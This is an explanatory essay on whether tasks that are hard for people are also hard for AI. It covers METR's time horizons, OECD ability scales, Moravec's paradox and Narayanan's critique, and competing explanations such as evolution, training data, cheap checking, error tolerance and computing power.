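The formula fails badly on videos. On one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR suspected that long videos contained irrelevant footage that viewers and models had to skip, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on another test that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. The length of the relevant part made almost no difference to the model's accuracy.

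This is only weak evidence against the difficulty version, because the length of a video doesn't measure how hard a question about it is for people. A person who can skip through an hour-long film may find the answer in two minutes. METR also suggests that a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. But longer software tasks generally take more steps, and errors build up. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 69-step task only half the time.

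The price of freelance work is also a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from real freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly related to what the client paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble those in other programming tests where the time humans take predicts AI success well. Price may depend on the client's budget or how urgently they need the work, so it is at best an indirect measure of difficulty.

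The time people need for a question can stop predicting whether AI will answer it correctly, even on a test where it once did. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did fairly badly and seemed to do worse on questions that took people longer. The link was weak for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model can answer nearly everything, its remaining mistakes may come from ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys, which have little to do with difficulty. Something similar might explain ChatGPT's results in school mathematics, since it got most of the questions right.

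METR excludes models from its main analysis when β is below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. If most models on a test fall below that level, it excludes the test. This is sensible for calculating horizons, but it means the published horizons come from tests on which the time people need for a task predicts AI failure reasonably well, or on which METR had to assume that it does. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long people would need for a task from how AI models perform on it, so it depends on the same relationship.

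### Rating AI on human ability scales

The OECD compares AI with people by level of ability rather than by time. Its nine indicators, published in a trial edition in 2025, rate AI's abilities from 1 to 5, with 5 at or near the full range of human ability. The table gives six of the indicators.

| Ability | AI's level in 2025 | An example from the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Writing a funny, personal wedding speech |
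| Vision | 3 | Guiding a robot through varied kitchen tasks |
| Language | 3 | Holding a conversation that depends on context |
| Manipulation | 2 | Setting a table |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Helping someone to assemble furniture |
| Social interaction | 2 | Taking turns at a road junction |

AI was rated higher for creativity than for manipulating objects, the opposite of what the specialness version predicts. But different experts wrote each scale, and there is no reason to think level 3 in creativity is as far from human ability as level 3 in object manipulation. We therefore can't tell from the table which ability arrived first.

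Some of the examples are also in a strange order. Winning a game with an unexpected strategy and successfully arguing a point in a political debate are at level 3 for creativity, below the wedding speech at level 4, though chatbots can now write a good wedding speech. The experts based their rating for social interaction on ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog rather than on driverless taxis, which take turns at junctions every day.

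Another approach is to rate individual test questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each question separately for its demands on abilities such as attention and verbal comprehension, and on specialist knowledge. GPT-4o also rated features such as how long or unusual a question is and how easy its answer is to guess. The researchers used a model's results on these questions to build a profile of its abilities and trained programs to predict whether it would answer new questions correctly.

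Separate ratings can distinguish questions that a single measure of difficulty would treat as the same. Recalling an obscure fact about chemistry and adding up a long column of figures might be equally hard for a particular person, but the first requires knowledge and the second requires sustained attention. A model with plenty of knowledge but poor attention would do well on the first and badly on the second. Zhou and colleagues also found that tests often make demands their designers didn't intend, so a low score on a mathematics test may partly reflect long or confusing wording.

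Researchers disagree about how many separate abilities AI models have. Zhou and colleagues cite one analysis that found a single general factor behind models' scores and another that found three, which resembled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A single factor would mean that the same tests tend to be hard for all models, but it wouldn't confirm the difficulty version, because those tests could still be easy for people.

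The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared people and models on something closer to a common scale. It took a method that ranks models by ability and tests by difficulty, and added human groups as if they were models, using scores from published studies.

| Group or model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Expert in the subject | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
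| Committee of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On this scale, the best models passed the average person in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025, which is the order the difficulty version predicts. But the researchers had first removed 8 of the 38 tests because human and AI difficulty didn't match well enough on them. Most of the human scores they set aside came from tests of common sense or simple visual reasoning. The agreement in the table is therefore partly a result of which tests they kept.

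When they put the removed tests back, the average person came out above the experts. The average person's scores came mostly from common-sense tests that had been hard for AI, and the method gives a lot of credit for passing those. Experts had mostly taken difficult science exams and had no common-sense scores, though they would surely have done well. Adding estimates for the missing scores put most of the expert groups back on top, so the strange result came partly from gaps in the data. Combining tests that are hard for people with tests that are hard only for machines on a single scale also contributed.

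### Ranking tasks within a field and between fields

Human difficulty can rank the tasks within each field perfectly and still be almost useless for ranking tasks from different fields. Suppose an AI system has a horizon of 12 hours in software and 15 minutes in computer chores, close to the estimates above, and β is 0.6 in both. METR's formula then gives these chances of success:

| Task | Time a person needs | AI's chance of success |
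|---|---|---|
| Short chore | 10 minutes | 59% |
| Medium chore | 30 minutes | 35% |
| Short software task | 1 hour | 90% |
| Long chore | 2 hours | 14% |
| Medium software task | 4 hours | 72% |
| Long software task | 16 hours | 44% |

In both software and chores, the tasks that take people longer are always harder for the AI, so the rank correlation between human and AI difficulty is 1 within each field. But across all six tasks, only 8 of the 15 pairs are in the same order for people and AI, which gives a rank correlation of (8 − 7)/15, or 0.07. Someone who knew only the human times would do little better than chance at predicting which of these tasks the AI could do.

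The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 made much the same mistake in their forecasts, ranking mental tasks accurately against one another but poorly against manual tasks.

People mostly use the human benchmark assumption to compare fields. Someone asking whether AI will automate driving before novel-writing, or the reverse, wants to know how far AI has come in each, which can't be determined from METR's strong results for software. METR's cross-domain comparison is more relevant, but it covers few kinds of work. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, need skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

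Dividing tasks into fields also gives defenders of the difficulty version an easy excuse whenever AI fails at something people find easy, because they can say that the task belongs to a different field. If the fields are small enough, predictions based on human difficulty will never be wrong. Narayanan's objection that the answer depends on which tasks someone chooses also applies to the choice of fields. The division between physical and mental work is fair, since Herbert Simon was already using it in 1960. The division between writing software and clicking on a moving advertisement is harder to defend, because few people would have thought of it before seeing AI fail.

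## Proposed explanations of the order

How hard a task is for people is a fair guide to how hard it is for AI when comparing software tasks, but a poor one when comparing a mental task with a physical one. Hans Moravec ran into this problem in the 1970s while trying to make computers see. He wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that computers had done worst at the things people do most naturally, "such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". At the time he blamed slow machines. Ten years later he proposed the evolutionary explanation that people now associate with him.

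### Moravec's evolutionary argument

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that natural selection has long been improving perception and movement. Animals that saw or moved badly left fewer descendants, so large parts of the brain became extremely good at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. Hardly anyone admires the older skills because nearly everyone inherits them. In a passage that AI as Normal Technology quotes, Moravec concludes that abstract thought is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it".

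Moravec (1991) proposed his explanation after the order had already been observed. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalls the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He introduces the claim that reasoning is easier than perception with the words "in hindsight". The early successes of chess programs and the early failures of robots therefore can't count as evidence for his explanation, since he built it to fit them.

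Moravec's forecasts are a fairer test, and they had mixed results. In 1991 he expected robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals between about 2000 and 2010, and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. Although his name is now attached to the idea that housework is hard for machines, he expected them to master it some 30 years before human-like reasoning. He expected narrow reasoning programs to keep improving in the meantime, but he thought they would need a robot's tidy internal model of its surroundings before they could reason about the world. Language models learned from text instead.

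*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape and advancing computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers did master theorem proving before hand-eye coordination. But chatbots were holding written conversations before AI could do prize-winning mathematics, and a robot outran the fastest people while other robots were still slow at folding clothes.

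Moravec wrote that the brain has a billion years of experience encoded in it. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks this explanation is partly right but incomplete, because the genome is too small to store that experience. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. Evolution can pass on an efficient way of learning, along with good eyes and hands, but each person has to learn the skills in one lifetime. On this view, movement is hard for AI because engineers haven't found learning methods as good as the brain's.

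An ability's evolutionary age can't explain the order by itself, because communication is also ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Erdil answers that communicating well brings little advantage in a species whose other members do it badly, so there was little selection pressure to improve it. He may be right, but an explanation that can use either age or selection pressure can fit most results after the fact. His predictions make it easier to test. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the reasoning parts of mathematics, software engineering, novels, music and digital art before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Machines were already making pictures and songs by then, but their best results in mathematics came later.

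### Why people expected the reverse

While Moravec's argument is about why movement is hard for machines, Mitchell explains why so many people expected it to be easy. She says people are largely unaware of how complicated their own seeing, talking and walking are, and assume these abilities are simple because they take little effort. She quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

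Mitchell finds the same mistake in Herbert Simon's remark that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. Simon is an awkward example, because in 1960 he expected eyes and hands to be harder for machines to replace than problem-solving. He seems to have thought fast perception was uninteresting rather than easy.

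Erdil suggests instead that the error arises because people call a task hard when the best performers are far better than everyone else. One mathematician may produce ten times as much research as another, while most people control their muscles about equally well, so mathematics looks harder. He predicts that, given equal training, the wider the gap between ordinary people and the best, the earlier AI should master the task, though he admits that this rule doesn't always work well.

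Neither account means that the tasks people find effortless must be the last ones AI can do. Mitchell's 2021 list of the hardest challenges for machines included carrying on a conversation, which ChatGPT could do by the end of 2022. She gives good reasons to distrust the difficulty version of the assumption, but they don't establish the opposite rule.

### Tasks that are easy or hard for both

Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In his January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, he argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, and that it seems true only because researchers ignore half of the tasks. He says researchers are interested in tasks such as playing soccer, which people can do and machines can't yet, because human success proves that the task is possible. Companies invest in tasks such as searching the web, which are hard for people and easy for machines,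 because the results are useful. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, and serious researchers tend to avoid tasks that look hopeless for both.

The table below has two tasks for each combination.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Telling which of two photographs is brighter; playing tic-tac-toe | Folding a mixed pile of laundry; setting a table |
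| Hard for people | Multiplying ten-digit numbers; playing grandmaster chess | Predicting share prices; deciphering a lost script |

Eight pairs of these tasks differ in difficulty both for people and for machines. In four of them, such as tic-tac-toe and the lost script, the same task is harder for both. In the other four, such as laundry and chess, the task that is harder for people is easier for machines. The rank correlation, excluding ties, is therefore (4 − 4)/8, or 0. Removing the top-left and bottom-right cells leaves only the four disagreeing pairs, which gives a correlation of −1. Keeping only those two cells gives +1.

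This shows how the choice of tasks could create the paradox, but not that it did. The correlation is 0 only because every cell has two tasks, and nobody knows how many tasks each cell would have in a fair sample of what people do. "Never tested" is also slightly overstated. Nobody had plotted such a sample, but METR had already found in 2025 that software tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which is evidence against the paradox as a general rule.

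Defenders can reply that Moravec, in both 1988 and 1991, compared reasoning only with perception and movement. Tic-tac-toe and lost scripts are irrelevant to that comparison. Narayanan's objection applies to the popular rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but not to Moravec's narrower claim.

The narrower claim, about perception and handling objects, has been only half right since then. Handling objects is still hard for robots, but AI became much better at recognising objects in pictures around 2012, more than a decade before it could do research mathematics. Narayanan uses this example to warn against complacency about robots. The ideas behind the breakthrough in vision dated from the 1980s and only needed faster chips, so robotics could advance just as suddenly. The winning robot's time in Beijing's half-marathon fell by more than two-thirds in a year, the kind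 of jump he had in mind.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning included STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that could plan how to stack blocks. Programs like it work when someone has specified all the rules, as in chess, but fail in ordinary situations, where reasoning requires common sense. Narayanan suspects that human reasoning depends on much older abilities, and that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to learn. AI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 without a body or any practice at handling objects, which counts against this view. But the result fits his distinction between closed and open domains, because a mathematical proof has fixed rules and a legal argument doesn't.

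He advises people to stop predicting which abilities come next and prepare for technologies that already exist, because new technologies spread slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. His advice suits driverless cars better than image generators, which reached more than 100 million people in a week.

### The refuted hypothesis about hard problems

Narayanan's examples of tasks hard for both people and machines include thousands of problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Narayanan wrote that there are "strong mathematical reasons" to think these problems will always be hard for AI.

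The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. With n choices, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999, two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that the steps needed by any method also grow exponentially, with at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c greater than 0.

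OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Leaving out smaller factors, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) steps.

The exponent still grows with n, but for large enough problems it is less than cn, however small the positive constant c is.

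Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a problem on which the algorithm helps. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, another NP-complete problem. P versus NP, the question of whether any fast method exists for such problems, is still open.

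Narayanan's example therefore still holds for solving every huge 3-SAT problem, which is as hard as it was before. It no longer holds for finding a fundamentally better algorithm, which AI has now done after people had failed for 27 years. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both are called "solving 3-SAT". The first is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that we are running out of practical problems that would need a fast method for every case.

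Experts had relied heavily on human difficulty in judging that 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, had no faster solution. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a two-year-old draft listing reasons to believe that certain problems have no faster solution. For 3SUM, the first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find one. The draft describes this as worth noting, but not as mathematical evidence. It had a better argument for P versus NP, but no equivalent for 3SUM. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the belief about 3SUM by publishing a faster method, based on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced.

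AI still fails at most of the hard problems people give it. OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the company's AI had solved under 10% of those it tried. That implies more than 3,300 failures, so many problems are still hard for both people and AI. It is hard to predict which of them AI will solve next. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but within five years it was finding proofs itself. He has given up predicting, though he still believes AI won't settle P versus NP on its own.

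### Training data

Evolution may not fully explain the order. Another possible explanation is the supply of examples. AI systems can learn from far more text, code, pictures and music than anyone could take in during a lifetime, because people have put so much of it online. Nobody has a comparable record of how people use their hands. A video of someone folding a shirt shows how the cloth moves but not how hard the fingers press.

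If AI abilities arrive earlier where there is more written material to learn from, that would explain why creative work arrived early without assuming that creativity is simple. It also fits the early arrival of conversation, which people find effortless but have written down in enormous quantities.

The availability of data explains driving less well, because companies have recorded huge amounts of it and the cars still need remote help. Most of those recordings show nothing unusual, so data on the unusual situations that matter may still be scarce, but allowing for this makes the explanation harder to test. In research mathematics, Erdil named a lack of good data as the only roadblock, and expected developers to overcome it by paying experts and having AI generate examples. AI's later success there suggests that a large stock of human examples helps but isn't essential.

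### Cheap checking

In mathematics, AI systems can learn from their own attempts instead of human examples, because the attempts are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The program Lean can check a proof without a mathematician, so a system can practise on its own. Mathematicians have also come to depend on such checks. Computational Complexity (2026) mentioned in September that Buckmaster, a mathematician, had held back a result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

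Narayanan suggested that the lack of a way to check answers limits AI's reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. He offered this only as a possibility, eight months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The explanation fits both that proof and METR's later finding that AI does much worse on tasks that require judgement.

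An earlier version of the idea led to poor predictions. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that computers would do relatively well where success was measurable and easy to evaluate. This is partly why they expected creative work to resist automation, but image generators learned from examples rather than from an explicit measure of success. The same principle implied early progress in mathematics, yet they rated mathematicians as very unlikely to be automated.

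It therefore seems that AI can learn a task early if developers have either many examples of it or a way to check many attempts quickly. Laundry has had neither. Anyone can see whether a shirt is properly folded, but each attempt takes a physical robot time, and someone has to crumple the shirt again before the next one.

### Tolerance for error

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed the conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. According to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), these included quick feedback, no long chains of reasoning and a tolerance for error. The condition about reasoning no longer fits well, since AI now produces proofs that require very long chains of it. The condition about tolerance for error has held up better.

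Suppose an AI system writes advertisements, and 30% of its drafts are usable. The chance that ten drafts are all unusable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so a client who asks for ten has about a 97% chance of getting at least one usable draft. If a self-driving car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, its chance of driving 100,000 miles without one is about e^(−10), or 0.005%. Only the copywriting system is good enough to use, even though the car gets 99.99% of its miles right and the copywriting system gets only 30% of its drafts right. To have a 97% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a serious mistake, the car would have to average no more than one every 3.3 million miles.

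The client's 97% depends on being able to recognise a good draft. Someone who picks one at random has only a 30% chance of getting a good one. Tolerance for error is therefore most useful where checking is easy, which also explains how AI succeeded at theorem proving. A single mistake makes a proof invalid, but a system can discard any number of failed attempts if a computer can identify the one that works.

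Engineers can also make a task more tolerant of errors. A Waymo car can stop and contact a remote worker, so a situation that might have led to a crash causes a delay instead. This may be why driverless taxis could start carrying passengers in 2020, when the software still couldn't handle every situation on its own.

Laundry is the main problem for the error tolerance explanation. A badly folded shirt does no harm, and the robot can try again, so folding should have arrived well before driving. Error tolerance helps explain why driving took so long after the first demonstrations, but not why physical work in general has come late.

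### Computing power

Moravec's original explanation was that computers were too slow. In 1978 he estimated that they were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the parts of the nervous system that handle tasks such as seeing. Twenty years later, he extended the comparison to the whole brain. The retina makes about ten million detections of edges and movement per second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions for each, or a billion per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers had computers that ran about one million instructions per second.

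Moravec's forecast that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030 was a good one. Erdil's estimates of that power range from Moravec's figure to 100 times as much, and he considers a single H100, a data-centre AI chip, roughly comparable to the brain.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that resources like these are a better basis for long-range forecasts than what AI can do today. He cites a table Andrew Ng published in 2016 of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention image generation, programming or mathematics, so anyone who extrapolated from it would have missed all three. If Erdil is right, some bad forecasts came from extrapolating from the AI of the day rather than from comparing AI with people.

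By Erdil's reckoning, four things would be enough for AI to do any mental task that a brain can do:

- about 10¹⁵ operations per second while it works
- about 10²⁴ operations of training, roughly what a brain performs in its first 30 years
- as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

He wrote in March 2025 that developers already had the first three for most tasks but lacked the algorithm, and that the leading systems had passed the training figure about two years earlier. He therefore expected AI to reach human level first where it has the most extra data and the brain's algorithms have the smallest advantage. On this basis, he expected scientific reasoning to be exposed to automation, although Eloundou and colleagues had treated scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist language models.

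Computing power explains why so many abilities arrived in the 2020s better than it explains their order, because a computer that matches a whole brain should have enough power for laundry as well as theorems. The time available for a task may matter more than total computing power. The 10,000 agents that spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem did the equivalent of 100 years of continuous work by one agent, while a robot has only a fraction of a second to react when a shirt slips from its grip.

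### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on five tasks. An asterisk marks a prediction published before the outcome was clear, either for that task or for a category that plainly includes it. The other entries apply the explanations in hindsight.

| Explanation | Driving | Images | Novels | Theorem proving | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy things are easy | Early* | Middle | Late* | Late* | Early* |
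| Evolution refined old skills | Late* | Early | Early* | Early* | Late* |
| Abundant data | Middle | Early | Early* | Middle | Late |
| Cheap checking | Middle | Late* | Late* | Early | Middle |
| Tolerance for error | Late* | Early | Early | Late* | Early |
| Computing power | Early* | No forecast | No forecast | Early* | Early* |
| Record by December 2026 | Driverless, but only in limited areas and with remote help | In wide use since 2023 | Good short passages, no proven novel | Famous problems solved | Slower than people |

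The starred entries in the first row come from Frey and Osborne's scores and the 2016 survey. Those in the last row of predictions come from Moravec, who expected household robots by 2010 based on his estimates of computing power. His two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about laundry, and the evolutionary explanation's prediction was correct.

Predictions based on evolution have the best record among those made beforehand. They were right about theorem proving and laundry and roughly right about driving, while the one about novels is undecided. These predictions are few, and driving and laundry are both physical tasks, so they aren't really independent successes. The evolutionary explanation for images, the task that surprised people most, was made in hindsight. So were most of the explanations based on data, which fit the five tasks about as well as the evolutionary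 ones.

The evolutionary and data explanations are hard to separate because hand skills are both ancient and poorly recorded. A company could partly separate them by recording people's hands for millions of hours, including the pressure of their fingers, and training robots on the result. If the robots still folded shirts badly, a shortage of data couldn't be the main obstacle. If they folded well, that would support the data explanation without ruling out Erdil's version of the evolutionary one, in which enough data can make up for a worse learning algorithm. The amount of data the robots needed would then matter, since a person can learn to fold a shirt from a few demonstrations.
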